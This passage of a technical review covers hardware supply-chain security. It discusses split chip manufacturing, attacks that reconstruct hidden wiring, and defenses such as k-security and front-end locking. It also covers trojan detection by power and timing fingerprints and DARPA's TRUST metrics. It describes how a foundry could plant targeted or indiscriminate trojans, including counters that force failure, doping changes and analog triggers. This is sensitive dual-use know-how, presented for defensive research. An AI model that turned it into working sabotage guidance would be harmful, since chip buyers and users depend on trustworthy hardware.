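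In their survey, Perez and Pagliarini summarize the Carnegie Mellon and Cornell demonstrations as having a fault rate near zero and a performance loss of about 5%. These are good results for prototypes, but small samples can't establish a low fault rate. If a team picked ten chips at random and all ten worked, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level. Perez and Pagliarini acknowledge that nobody can measure the yield, the share of good chips, without mass production.

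Engineers at Sandia and the chip company Novati had much worse initial results with a later chip with eight metal layers, four from each foundry. Walraven, Jenkins and colleagues report in *Failure Analysis and Process Verification of High Density Copper ICs* that every chip on every wafer failed its first tests.

They found two main causes. Near the center of the wafers, many vias in the upper layers did not connect because the second foundry's etching had broken through a thin protective layer and the copper underneath had oxidized. Near the edge, wires had short-circuited because the second foundry had placed the wafers face down on a vacuum holder, which damaged the 35 nm film the first foundry had applied.

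A thicker protective layer and changes to the etching fixed the broken connections. The first foundry replaced its film with a coating 470 nm thick to prevent the short circuits, and the second switched to a holder that touched only the edge of the wafer. That work was still in progress when the team wrote its paper. Both foundries had to change their procedures, which required them to share information about what had gone wrong. Partners who distrusted each other would find this harder, because accidental damage and sabotage can look alike.

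The front-end foundry can also sabotage a chip without adding any circuitry, by making transistors that wear out early. Hiding the wiring offers little protection against an attacker who only wants the chip to fail. In *Detecting reliability attacks during split fabrication using test-only BEOL stack*, Vaidyanathan, Das and Pileggi (2014) proposed detecting such sabotage with a back end built only for testing.

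### Why industry did not adopt it

A working group of the National Defense Industrial Association reviewed ways to use commercial foundries safely. Its report, *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), found no near-term prospect of split manufacturing with an untrusted front end. An engineer from Sandia, which had practical experience with split manufacturing, led the review of this method.

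The working group's main objection was that each pair of foundries amounts to a new process. Besides wafers from a foundry, a chip designer needs software settings, tested design blocks and evidence that the chips will last, all specific to the process. Data for one foundry's complete process does not carry over to a chip that another foundry finishes. With three possible front-end foundries and two back-end ones, the industry would have to qualify six combinations. The report cites an estimate by the head of one chip company that the industry spends about $500 million a year developing design blocks just for TSMC, the large Taiwanese foundry.

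Foundries would also have to license some of their most closely held data to each other, including details of materials and alignment. Perez and Pagliarini point out that foundries compete to offer the best silicon and rarely cooperate. IBM, Samsung and GlobalFoundries once had an alliance called the Common Platform, which might have made split manufacturing easier, but it no longer exists.

Military orders brought in little money to make up for the trouble. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) estimated that GlobalFoundries earned less than 2% of its revenue from the Trusted Foundry contract.

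The institute nevertheless recommended split manufacturing. It feared that GlobalFoundries would leave the trusted program, and it compared five fallback plans, including building a complete government foundry and relying on off-the-shelf parts. It preferred a government-owned plant that would add the back end to wafers from any commercial supplier. The institute had also recommended split manufacturing in 2015, and it complained that the department had not followed all of its advice.

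A government plant would ease the licensing problem because it would not compete with the front-end foundry for customers. The plant would still have to qualify a process with each new supplier, so the institute was probably too optimistic about switching suppliers. The working group's assessment has proved more accurate. Even the institute's plan would have required a commercial foundry willing to sell unfinished wafers and share the data needed to finish them.

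### Chiplets on a trusted base

The working group preferred dividing a design into several complete chips. Each foundry could then use its ordinary process from start to finish, and only the confidential parts would have to come from a trusted foundry. In some cases a buyer might avoid needing a trusted foundry by dividing the design between two foundries, so that neither could work out the whole unless they shared information.

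Research on split manufacturing has since moved in this direction, helped by the growing commercial use of chiplets, small chips that work together in one package. Companies such as AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia now build some products this way. In many designs the chiplets sit on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wires between them. If a trusted foundry makes the interposer, the chiplet makers never see how the whole system connects.

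Splitting a design into chiplets hides less than a low cut through a single chip, because each chiplet's foundry still has a complete drawing of that chiplet and can alter anything inside it. If the lock from the earlier example fits on one chiplet, UNLOCK is as exposed as on an ordinary chip.

Some researchers therefore want the interposer to enforce security rules on the chiplets as well as connect them. This requires an active interposer, which contains both transistors and wires. Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026), in *2.5D Root of Trust*, note that a foundry can make one with 65 or 90 nm technology, which is old enough for a trusted domestic plant to realistically use.

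In this design, every request from a chiplet to shared memory passes through a monitor in the interposer. The monitor checks which chiplet sent the request, which address it targets and whether the chiplet has permission, and blocks anything the rules don't expressly allow. The interposer's own circuits identify the sender, so one chiplet cannot impersonate another. Further circuits check the messages that processors exchange to keep their copies of shared data consistent. Without these checks, a trojan could use such messages to overwrite memory that its chiplet isn't allowed to access.

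These message checks slowed a 64-core system by about 4% on average. The complete design used 3.2% less power and 18.5% less silicon than one with a passive interposer and no protection. But the silicon saving came from moving the communication network and voltage regulators into the interposer, which a designer could do without the security features.

Adding transistors to an interposer also means more defective ones. Gu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Leveraging 3D Technologies for Hardware Security*, cite calculations for a manufacturing process with 2,000 defects per square meter:

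| Share of the interposer containing transistors | Yield |
|---|---|
| None | 94.1% |
| 1% | 93.9% |
| 10% | 92.4% |
| All | 61.5% |

The circuits in Williams and colleagues' design fill only 2.68% of the interposer, so the yield loss should be small. Moving large parts of the chiplets' logic into the interposer would hide more from their makers but could reduce yield far more.

Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, extend the idea to hardware that runs AI language models. Running these models moves large amounts of data between chiplets in predictable patterns, which a malicious chiplet might use to reconstruct a model's design or steal its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Both 2026 papers are reviews that share several authors and draw heavily on those authors' earlier work, so they are not independent evidence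 that the approach works.

The monitors control access but cannot check whether a chiplet's results are correct. A trojan that corrupts results while using only permitted memory would pass every access check. The approach also depends on an interposer maker that everyone trusts, because that maker controls both the monitors and the connections between the parts. A US agency can hire a domestic foundry, but rivals who each supply chiplets may not agree on one.

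## Guessing the hidden wires of a split chip

Split manufacturing keeps a design secret only if the front-end foundry can't work out the wires it never receives. The foundry has the position of every gate, the lowest layers of wiring and the loose ends where that wiring stops. It often supplies the standard cells too, so its engineers can recognize each gate by its shape. Perez and Pagliarini consider it trivial for such an attacker to extract an incomplete netlist. The attacker then has to work out which loose ends connect to each other.

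### Why position gives away wiring

Design software places connected gates close together because short wires are faster and use less power and space. It does this for the whole chip before anyone divides the layout, so the positions of the gates in the bottom layers reflect the wiring in the top layers. Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues (2018), in *Raise Your Game for Split Manufacturing*, measured the distances between connected gates in five large test circuits. The median was about 3 microns, although some long wires raised the averages to between 13 and 19 microns.

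An attacker can therefore join each loose end to the nearest plausible partner. In 2013 Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?*, introduced this method as the proximity attack. They considered chips that designers had divided into blocks. The foundry sees the wires inside each block, but not the ones that run between blocks or to the chip's own inputs and outputs. The attack has four steps:

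1. Pick a block input that has no visible connection.
2. List everything that could drive it, namely the unused outputs of other blocks and the unused inputs of the chip.
3. Cross out any candidate that would create a loop, in which a signal feeds back into the gates that produced it. Designers rarely use such loops outside a few structures that are easy to recognize.
4. Connect the nearest remaining candidate, then start again with the next input.

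In the smallest circuit tested, one block input sits at position (1, 6) on a grid. The nearest chip inputs are at (0, 6) and (0, 5), which are 1 and about 1.41 units away. The attack correctly chooses the closer one, (0, 6).

The software also normally brings a signal into a block only once, even if the signal feeds several gates there, and branches it inside. Each output therefore connects to only one input of that block. With N missing connections, this reduces the number of possible wirings from 2^(N²) to N!. For ten connections, the number falls from about 10^30 to about 3.6 million.

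Rajendran and colleagues ran the attack on nine small circuits, each divided into two blocks and laid out for a 45 nm process. On average, the attack correctly recovered 96% of the missing connections. On random inputs, most of the reconstructed circuits had errors in fewer than 6% of their output bits.

### Attacks on larger circuits

The largest of those nine circuits had 3,513 gates, and the test set dates from 1985. Modern designs also tend to be "flattened", meaning the software places all the gates together instead of block by block. The loose wire ends are then scattered across the whole chip, and the nearest one is less likely to be the right match.

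Perez and Pagliarini describe two later attacks that use more clues. Wang and colleagues treated the problem as a network flow, a standard way of finding the best overall set of pairings. The original method, by contrast, can match one loose end to a partner that belongs to another. They also added three clues from electrical engineering. A gate can drive only a limited load, a loose end usually points toward its destination, and a signal has to arrive before the next clock tick.

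Zhang and colleagues trained a machine-learning program on pairs of loose ends, some truly connected and some not, and gave it positions, wiring, cell sizes and pin types. Training requires complete layouts, which a foundry might not have if it has only ever received front ends.

The survey's figures show how much the results vary:

| Attack | Circuit | Gates | Cut after | Connections guessed correctly |
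|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest partner, design in blocks | c7552 | 3,513 | Not stated | 94% |
| Nearest partner, flattened design | c7552 | 3,513 | Not stated | 42% |
| Network flow | c7552 | 3,513 | Not stated | 93% |
| Nearest partner, flattened design | b18 | 94,249 | Not stated | Under 1% |
| Network flow | b18 | 94,249 | Not stated | 17% |
| Gate positions | superblue1 | 847,000 | Metal 2 | 5.5% |
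| Machine learning | superblue1 | 847,000 | Metal 4 | 2.6% |
| Machine learning | superblue1 | 847,000 | Metal 6 | 2.1% |

### Why the success rates disagree

Size explains much of the difference. A larger circuit has more loose ends within reach of each other, so an attacker has more candidates for each connection and more chances to pick the wrong one. Patnaik and colleagues give the example of a chip with 500 hidden connections. Even if an attacker narrowed each one down to 1.4 candidates on average, about 10^73 complete wirings would remain.

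An attack's success also depends on the height of the cut. The network-flow attack recovered about 13% of the connections in the unprotected c7552 circuit when the cut came after the first metal layer. In another set of experiments on the same circuit, it recovered an average of 97.8% with cuts after the third, fourth and fifth layers. A higher cut leaves fewer wires to guess, and the visible wiring below it runs most of the way to their destinations. On superblue1, a cut after the eighth layer leaves 1.2% as many loose ends as a cut after the second. A success rate reported without the layer of the cut therefore lacks one of the most important facts needed to interpret it.

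Studies of these attacks also count success differently. Some attacks produce a shortlist for each loose end instead of a single guess. On superblue1, cut after the second layer, the best shortlists included the true partner 82% of the time, but choosing the nearest candidate from them was right in fewer than 1% of cases, so the same experiment could be reported with either figure.

Perez and Pagliarini conclude that the security of split manufacturing is still under debate, which they attribute to a lack of shared test circuits and measures. The evidence supports a slightly firmer conclusion, because published attacks that use only the front end can reconstruct small circuits but come nowhere near reconstructing a large one, and commercial chips are far larger than superblue1. These results date from 2013 to 2019, though, and Perez and Pagliarini expected machine learning to find subtler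 patterns in the design software's output. An attacker might also need to reconstruct only part of the chip.

### What a thief needs and what a saboteur needs

Suppose a chip has 100 hidden wires and an attacker guesses each one correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of getting all 100 right is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%, so a thief who wants to manufacture exact copies will probably fail. But a saboteur who needs only the five wires around UNLOCK, the signal that opens the device in the earlier example, has a 0.96^5, or about 82%, chance of getting them all right.

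The errors would not be independent, because if each output has one partner, a wrong guess takes another wire's partner and causes a second error. If all errors came in swapped pairs, the thief's chance would be 0.96^50, or about 13%. The saboteur's chance would stay near 82% unless some of the five wires were likely to be swapped with each other.

The saboteur is also unlikely to succeed at the rates for larger circuits. The chance of getting all five wires right is about 1 in 7,000 at 17% per wire and about 3 in a billion at 2%. These figures assume that the attacker guesses blindly, but an engineer with a shortlist could spend weeks on a few important wires and ignore the rest. Chips also contain repeated blocks, and Perez and Pagliarini point out that once an attacker has recovered one copy, a quick inspection might reveal the others.

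### Attackers who already hold the netlist

So far, the attacker has had only the front end. Garg and Rajendran (2017), in *Split Manufacturing*, call this the weak attack model. In their strong model, the attacker also has the full netlist and wants to plant a trojan rather than steal the design.

A strong attacker can see from the netlist which gate drives UNLOCK, and so only has to find that gate on the chip, without guessing any wires. The visible wiring makes this fairly easy in an ordinary layout. If the netlist shows an AND gate that takes its inputs from two particular neighbors, the attacker looks for an AND gate with those neighbors. Most gates have surroundings distinctive enough that only one place on the chip will fit.

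Such an attacker doesn't always imply a traitor inside the design company, as Perez and Pagliarini's objection assumes. Garg and Rajendran note that the designs of standard encryption circuits, including efficient hardware versions, are public. Rivals who build a machine together also all know its design, because they agreed on it. The strong attacker is therefore the normal threat for a joint project, at least if one of the partners makes the front end, though it is an unusual threat for a chip buyer.

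A working chip is nearly as useful to an attacker as the netlist. Chen and colleagues, whose attack Perez and Pagliarini also describe, represented every possible hidden connection as a switch. They then used a solver, a program that searches for settings that satisfy a list of logical conditions, to find switch positions that made the circuit behave like the working chip. For every circuit they tried, the recovered wiring computed the same outputs as the original, though it was not always identical. These circuits included the 94,249-gate b18, on which the network-flow attack reached only 17%.

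Military chips aren't for sale, so a foundry may have trouble getting one. Garg and Rajendran therefore assume that nobody has made the chip before, or at least that nobody can buy earlier copies. A partner in a joint project would presumably receive working chips as part of its share. The hidden wires might then stay secret only until the first delivery, and any later production run would be exposed.

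### Moving gates and rerouting wires

Most defenses try to keep the positions of gates from revealing how they are wired. Designers can move connected gates apart, route wires indirectly, or lift wires, which means routing them above the cut so the front-end foundry never sees them. Rajendran and colleagues proposed swapping the pins of a block so that the nearest pin is often the wrong match. Fewer than 20 swaps were enough for most of their circuits.

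Patnaik and colleagues compared published results for several such defenses on small circuits:

| Defense | Average share of connections guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Moving selected gates | 92% |
| Swapping the pins of blocks | 87% |
| Rerouting selected wires | 72% |
| Placing all gates at random | 57% |
| Rerouting that also respects manufacturing limits | 21% |
| Shuffling the netlist before layout | 0% |

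The researchers did not all use the same circuits or cuts, so small differences mean little.

Rajendran and colleagues argued that this measure, by which pin swapping appears to achieve almost nothing, is the wrong one for judging a defense. After the swaps, an average of 42% of the output bits were wrong in the attacker's reconstructed circuit. In one circuit the attacker made 85% of the connections correctly and still got half the output bits wrong, which is no better than chance. A few well-chosen errors make the design useless to a thief, but they do much less to stop a saboteur, who still has most of the wires right and doesn't need the reconstructed circuit to work.

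The method in the last row is Patnaik and colleagues' own. They swap some of the connections in the netlist before the software lays out the chip. The software then places the gates for an incorrect design, and the wires in the upper layers restore the correct one. The network-flow attack recovered none of the swapped connections. The method increased power by 11.5% and delay by 10% on the small circuits, and by 3.5% and 2.7% on the large ones, with no increase in area.

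These results are impressive given the overhead, but they show only that an attack built to exploit conventional layouts fails on a misleading one. An attacker who knew about the method could look for signal paths that no sensible designer would choose. Patnaik and colleagues recognized this and left it as an open challenge. On the large circuits they could measure only the attacker's shortlists, and some of these hardly changed, with the average on superblue1 rising from 4.63 candidates to 4.69.

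### Hiding a gate among look-alikes

*Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) addresses an attacker who already has the netlist. Its defense is meant to leave several places on the chip that could each be the gate the attacker is looking for, rather than to hide the design.

They called their measure k-security. A match pairs every gate in the netlist with a gate of the same type on the chip, so that every visible wire corresponds to a wire in the netlist. A netlist gate u is k-secure if there are k matches, φ₁ to φₖ, that each pair it with a different gate on the chip, so that φᵢ(u) ≠ φⱼ(u) whenever i ≠ j. The chip is k-secure if every gate is k-secure.

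Garg and Rajendran give the example of DES, an older encryption standard that scrambles data in 16 identical rounds. An attacker who can flip the lowest bit of the output of round 14 can work out the secret key. If the designer hides all the wires between rounds, the foundry sees 16 identical blocks and cannot tell which is round 14. That output bit is then 16-secure, and an attacker who picks a block at random will be wrong 15 times out of 16.

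This guarantee follows from the structure of the circuit and holds even against an attacker who knows the whole design. But it requires that the layout reveal nothing about the hidden wires. If the blocks sat in a row in the order of the rounds, the foundry could find round 14 by counting along the row. Imeson and colleagues therefore had the software lay out the front end without telling it which gates the hidden wires would connect.

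The costs are high. Their hidden wires run through a separate tier of silicon, and each wire needs large contacts to reach it. Garg and Rajendran reproduce figures for a circuit of 160 gates, which are easiest to compare as multiples of the unprotected version:

| Security level k | Power | Delay | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no protection) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 1.73 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 3.2 |
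| 48 (all wires hidden) | 1.92 | 2.14 | 5.0 |

Most of the extra power and delay comes with the first step, from one candidate to two. On large circuits, high levels of security might make the wiring impossible to fit. Putting two copies of the circuit on the chip and connecting only one of them also reaches k = 2, with less added power and delay but twice as many gates.

A chip's k can be no higher than the number of gates of its rarest type. If a chip has only one gate of some type, the attacker can always identify it, and the whole chip is only 1-secure. Working out a chip's k is also an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves it quickly for every large circuit. Garg and Rajendran accept that the measure may be too strict, because it requires every gate to be protected when only a few may be worth attacking.

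An attacker could also target all k candidates instead of choosing one. Garg and Rajendran consider a trojan that tries them one after another, and argue that the extra circuitry would make it larger and easier to detect. They also think that altering all the candidates at once would not produce the effect the attacker wants. That depends on the circuit, since an attacker can succeed against DES and its successor AES by altering every indistinguishable part at once. The repetition that gives these circuits a high k also makes them easier to attack this way.

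### Measuring what distance gives away

Tests against a particular attack don't reveal how a layout would fare against a better one. Sengupta, Patnaik and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Split Manufacturing*, proposed measuring the clue itself. For any two gates, let X be 1 if they are connected and 0 if not, and let D be the distance between them. The mutual information between X and D is

I(X; D) = H(X) − H(X | D)

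The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, the attacker's uncertainty about the connection X, and H(X | D) is the uncertainty that remains once the attacker knows the distance D. The difference is how much the attacker learns about the connection from the distance.

As a simplified example, suppose half of all pairs are connected, so H(X) is 1 bit. If 90% of nearby pairs are connected but only 10% of distant pairs are, knowing the distance reduces the uncertainty by about 0.53 bits, to 0.47. If half the pairs are connected at every distance, knowing the distance doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all. Connected pairs are a tiny minority in real circuits, but the calculation is the same.

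Placing all the gates at random reduced the mutual information by 97% on average across ten small circuits, but with some layout overheads of up to 600%. Sengupta and colleagues looked for methods with lower overheads. One method sorts the gates into groups so that no two connected gates share a group, then gives each group its own region of the chip. Another groups gates of the same type, since these seldom connect to each other. These methods reduced the mutual information by 87% to 90%. They typically required about 60% more area and 50% more power, and added less than 18% to the delay. A finer grouping by type needed even more area.

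All these reductions in mutual information apply to a cut after the first metal layer. For higher cuts, the team measured how far its methods reduced the success of the network-flow attack:

| Cut after | Average reduction in correct guesses | Connections still recovered in c7552, with gates grouped by type |
|---|---|---|
| Metal 1 | 5.27 times | 4.3% |
| Metal 2 | 3.19 times | 17.1% |
| Metal 3 | 1.73 times | 39.3% |
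| Metal 4 | 1.4 times | 57.9% |
| Metal 5 | 1.3 times | 62.5% |
| Metal 6 | 1.2 times | 70.7% |

The protection fades with a higher cut because the software has to connect the scattered gates, and the visible wires have already brought the loose ends back together. When the cut came after the sixth layer, even random placement made the circuits easier to attack than unprotected ones. The defense therefore works best with a low cut, which is the hardest kind for the trusted foundry to finish.

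A low score means that the distances between pairs of gates reveal little, however the attacker analyzes them. The score doesn't cover other clues, such as the direction of a loose end or the load a gate can drive. It also has little relevance to an attacker who has the netlist and so already knows what connects to what.

### Locking the front end

*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (Sengupta, Nabeel and colleagues, 2019) applies the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a key. The method adds gates that make the chip compute wrong results unless each receives the correct bit of a 128-bit key. The bits come from cells that always output 0 or always output 1. Software places these cells at random, and the wires from the cells to the gates run entirely through the back end, so the front-end foundry can see all the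 cells and gates but not which cell feeds which gate.

The usual clues don't help because the positions are random, there are no visible wires to follow, and a constant signal has no timing constraints and cannot form a loop. In tests on circuits with tens of thousands of gates, the network-flow attack got 51% of the key bits right with a cut after the fourth layer and 54% with a cut after the sixth. Random guessing would get 50%. The attack recovered 15% and 32% of the ordinary hidden wires, respectively.

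If the attacker can only guess, the chance of finding the whole 128-bit key is (1/2)^128, or about 3 × 10^−39. Even if the attacker could guess each bit correctly 54% of the time, the chance would be only about 6 × 10^−35. Unlike defenses that only move gates around, this defense doesn't depend on splitting the chip at a low metal layer.

Locking also adds relatively little overhead. The finished chips were 9% to 10% smaller than unprotected versions, because the locking method removes some of the original logic, but they used 15% to 20% more power and were about 6% slower. The overhead was much higher for very small circuits, one of which used 70% more power.

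The team published a proof that covers an attacker who relies on the network-flow attack's five clues. It assumes that none of these clues reveals anything about the key and that the attacker has no working chip to compare with. Partners who share a design cannot rely on the proof, because an attacker with the original netlist could simulate it and use the simulation in place of a working chip. The proof also concerns only recovery of the entire key, and a saboteur whose target lies in an easily read part of the chip may not need the key.

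Sengupta and colleagues suggested, for future work, routing the key wires to the chip's outer contacts and having a trusted packaging company set the bits. This would remove the need for a second foundry to finish the wafer, a need that was industry's main objection to split manufacturing. But the untrusted foundry would make all the ordinary wiring, so only the key would remain hidden.

### Targeted and indiscriminate sabotage

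Garg and Rajendran claim only that splitting a chip hinders changes made "in a targeted way". To open a lock or leak a key, an attacker has to find a particular place on the chip. Moving gates, lifting wires and locking the front end make that place harder to find, and k-security makes the attacker choose among several candidates. An attacker who only wants the chip to fail can alter it in any of many places.

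Suppose an attacker adds a counter that waits for a trillion clock ticks and then forces a wire to 0. The counter needs a clock signal, which the attacker can find because every storage cell has a clock input and the foundry knows what its storage cells look like. The wire it forces to 0 can be almost any busy one. Memories are also good targets because their regular pattern of cells is recognizable even without the upper wiring. According to Perez and Pagliarini, ordinary pattern-matching software can identify the pieces. An attacker can also make transistors that wear out early, which doesn't require a particular target.

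The defenses do little to prevent any of this. On a 16-secure chip, an attacker who picks a candidate at random misses the intended gate 15 times out of 16, but every miss damages a working part of the chip. Locking has the same weakness, because the added gates need their key bits for as long as the chip runs. A trojan that interferes with any one of them could corrupt the results without revealing the key.

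A foundry that indiscriminately sabotages a customer's chips still has its own machines, whereas a partner that disables a shared machine loses its own use of it. That loss might deter a partner that depends on the machine, but it would not deter one that wanted the project to fail, or one that planned to leave and had set the counter to run out afterwards. A similar difference could arise among developers who train a model together, since inferring what the others contributed takes more knowledge than spoiling the result.

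## Looking for trojans by electrical tests, and laying out chips to leave no room for them

Splitting a chip's manufacture makes a targeted trojan harder to plant, but the buyer still receives chips that someone else made. The cheapest way to examine them is to run them, because every chip already goes through electrical tests before sale. These tests also leave the chip intact, unlike most microscope methods.

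### Why ordinary tests miss rare triggers

A small set of input patterns is enough to find most manufacturing defects. A broken wire, for example, spoils the result for many inputs, so at least one pattern in the set will reveal it. In *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, Jin and Makris needed only 163 patterns to exercise every part of a small encryption circuit. Such a set can miss a trojan, because the trojan's author chooses the input that sets it off and can pick one that no tester is likely to try.

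More testing helps very little. Against the 64-bit trigger in the earlier example, a year of random tests at a billion a second would cover about 0.17% of the possible values. A 32-bit trigger would take about four seconds to hit at the same speed, but the attacker chooses the trigger's length, and each extra bit doubles the tester's work.

Testers can also concentrate on conditions that rarely occur inside the chip, on the theory that an attacker would use one to trigger a trojan. Jin and Makris doubted this approach, because an attacker who expects it can choose a less rare condition. Even testing every possible input would miss a trojan that doesn't change the chip's outputs, such as one that leaks a key by radio.

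A trojan can also be too small to notice. Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) quotes Dean Collins, then deputy director of DARPA's microelectronics office. Collins thought that 1,000 extra transistors could do "very interesting things" and would probably go unnoticed among a billion.

### Fingerprints from power and timing

A dormant trojan is still wired into the chip. Its trigger draws a little current, and it slightly slows the signals it reads. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed looking for these effects with a technique from codebreaking. Codebreakers extract keys from side channels, which are physical quantities such as power use, heat or electromagnetic emissions that depend on what a chip is computing. The same measurements can serve as a fingerprint of a chip design:

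1. The buyer takes a few chips from a batch and measures them while they process a fixed set of inputs.
2. A laboratory takes those chips apart to confirm that they match the design.
3. Analysts build a statistical model of how genuine chips differ from one another.
4. The buyer runs the same inputs through the remaining chips and rejects any whose measurements fall outside the model.

The third step is needed because small differences in manufacturing can change a circuit's speed or power use by 7.5% in either direction. A trojan that adds 0.01% to the power use has an effect 750 times smaller, so a simple comparison of power readings won't find it. But much of the natural variation follows a pattern. A chip that uses more power than average tends to do so throughout the test, whereas a trojan adds power only at particular moments. Testers can use signal processing to remove the variation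 that genuine chips share, then search what is left for signs of a trojan.

The team simulated this on encryption circuits with trojans that took up between 0.01% and 1.4% of the circuit's area. Agrawal reports in the abstract that the method could find trojans a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the main circuit. According to Jin and Makris, it works well when the trojan is fairly large and the chips vary little, but it can miss small trojans when the manufacturing process varies a lot.

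These trojans were also large by the standards of a modern chip. On a chip with a billion transistors, 0.01% is 100,000, a hundred times more than in Collins's example. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require engineers to design chips differently.

Jin and Makris measured timing instead. A trojan too small to noticeably change a chip's total power consumption can still cause a noticeable delay on one of its thousands of signal paths. They simulated 990 genuine copies of an encryption circuit and 800 copies with trojans, varying the speed of the components by up to 7.5%. With 163 input patterns and 64 outputs, each chip yielded 163 × 64 = 10,432 delays. For each output, they reduced each chip's delays to three numbers, plotted these as a point in space, and drew the tightest surface around the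 points for genuine chips. A chip passed only if each of its 64 points lay inside or near the surface for that output.

The method caught every trojan that altered a signal, although these took up only 0.13% of the area. It was less successful with a trojan that only read a signal. That trojan was about six times larger but added less delay, so for timing tests a trojan's connections matter more than its size. Jin and Makris concluded that their method needed further development to find trojans that only read signals.

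A test with 64 parts also has 64 chances to reject a good chip. If each surface wrongly excluded one genuine chip in a thousand, independently of the others, the whole test would reject 1 − 0.999^64, or about 6%, of a clean batch. The buyer could loosen the limits to accept those chips, but more trojans would then pass.

### The need for known-good chips

Fingerprinting detects chips that differ from others in their batch. If the foundry put the trojan into its masks, every chip in the batch has it, and fingerprinting finds no difference. The method therefore depends on the second step, in which a laboratory confirms that the sample is genuine. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, object to detection methods that assume a clean chip is available, because a buyer who distrusts the foundry has no reason to believe it delivered one.

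A known-good chip is the reference for these tests, as the design is when an inspector compares a chip with its layout. The laboratory still has to make that comparison on a sample to establish that those chips are good, so an electrical fingerprint can extend the result to other chips but cannot replace the comparison. Extending the result is useful because a foundry might put a trojan in only one chip in fifty, and a laboratory that dissects five chips would then probably see only clean ones. The fingerprint from those five would be free of the trojan's effects, and the altered chips might stand out against it.

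The sample may have to be large, however. Jin and Makris expected their timing method to need more known-good chips than the power method, and every chip in the sample is lost. Some later methods compare similar regions of a single chip, which cancels much of the variation between chips and reduces the need for a sample. These methods work only if the trojan affects some of those regions and not others.

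Rivals who share a batch of chips could each pick a sample at random and take it apart, so that neither had to rely on the other to say what a genuine chip looks like. Each would need a capable laboratory and a way to make sure that nobody swapped the remaining chips afterwards.

### DARPA's attempt to measure detection

DARPA set up a program called TRUST in Integrated Circuits to measure how well such methods work. According to DARPA's *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008), MIT Lincoln Laboratory led a government red team, which played the attacker. Another government team produced chips and software for the trials, and a third, at Johns Hopkins University, worked out how to score the contractors. The program covered tampering at the foundry, tampering during design, and programmable chips.

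The scoring used two rates, the share of altered transistors that a method finds and the share of good transistors that it wrongly flags. *DARPA “TRUST in IC’s” Effort* (Collins, 2007) illustrates the trade-off between them with a chip of a million transistors, two of which have been altered. A method that examines single transistors finds one of the two and wrongly flags four others, for a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 4 in a million. Another method identifies only a misbehaving block of 2,048 transistors. The block contains both altered transistors, so the detection rate is 100%, but the method has also flagged 2,046 good ones, about 2 in every thousand on the chip.

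*Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives the first-year targets. For a chip from an untrusted foundry, contractors had 480 hours to examine 100,000 transistors. They had to find 90% of the altered ones and wrongly flag no more than one good transistor in a thousand. The detection target for tampering during the design of a custom chip was 80%.

A false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce a million false alarms on a chip with a billion transistors. If the chip contained 1,000 trojan transistors and the method found 900 of them, fewer than one in a thousand flagged transistors would belong to a trojan. The program planned to tighten the targets in its second and third years, presumably for this reason.

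Showing that a method meets such a target also takes many samples. Wilt and colleagues calculated that an examiner would have to check 2,302 good items without a false alarm to be 90% confident that the true rate is below one in a thousand. One small chip has enough transistors for a method that checks them individually, but a fingerprint gives only one result per chip, so the same demonstration would take 2,302 genuine chips.

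Wilt and colleagues also argued that a foundry's good record proves nothing about its next chip. An adversary may leave most designs alone because the risk of exposure outweighs the gain, then alter an important one. The buyer therefore has to check each design separately, using measurements that only trusted people have made. This argument applies to any long partnership between rivals, because delivering honestly for years might be the easiest way for one partner to prepare to cheat.

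DARPA does not appear to have published how well the contractors did. The program reached its third phase, for which Raytheon received $10.7 million in February 2010, according to Defense Industry Daily. Since each phase had pass-or-fail targets, this suggests that the earlier results were at least encouraging. But much of the work on foundry tampering relied on X-rays and on taking chips apart, so even good results would be little evidence of how well electrical tests work. Later in 2010 DARPA sought proposals for a successor program to determine what a finished chip does and whether anyone had altered it.

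### Trojans that add almost nothing

Electrical fingerprints work on trojans that add circuitry, but attackers can keep the additions very small. In 2013 researchers showed that a foundry could plant a trojan by changing the doping of existing transistors. Doping, the controlled addition of other elements to silicon, determines how each transistor behaves. This kind of trojan has no extra gates or wires, so it may add hardly any measurable power use or delay, and the chip looks normal under an optical microscope. Another team reported a year later that an electron microscope can reveal the changes, though this takes extra work.

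In 2016 researchers made a chip with an analog trigger, which responds to a gradually changing electrical quantity instead of a pattern of 1s and 0s. Such a trigger can be far smaller than a digital one, and logic-only simulations do not represent it. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan designed a trojan that advanced fingerprinting could not detect while it was dormant.

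Unlike a change in doping, an analog trigger needs space on the chip. One response was therefore to locate and count the empty places in a layout that could hold such a trigger, so that the designer can try to close them before the layout goes to the foundry.

### A contest over empty space

Standard cells sit in rows on a chip, and design software leaves gaps between them to make room for routing wires. An attacker at the foundry who wants to add gates needs some of those gaps, as well as unused tracks for the new wires. Designers have often proposed filling the gaps with dummy cells, but these do nothing, so an attacker can remove them and use the space.

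Knechtel and colleagues organized a contest to find out whether designers could do better. It ran from late 2022 to March 2023, and the paper appeared in 2025. The defenders, called blue teams, received layouts of six encryption circuits, the largest with about 264,000 cells. They had to return layouts that did the same job, met every timing limit and followed every manufacturing rule. The organizers banned dummy cells and spare parts. Fourteen teams registered, but only four, with 23 designers in total, got through the qualifying round.

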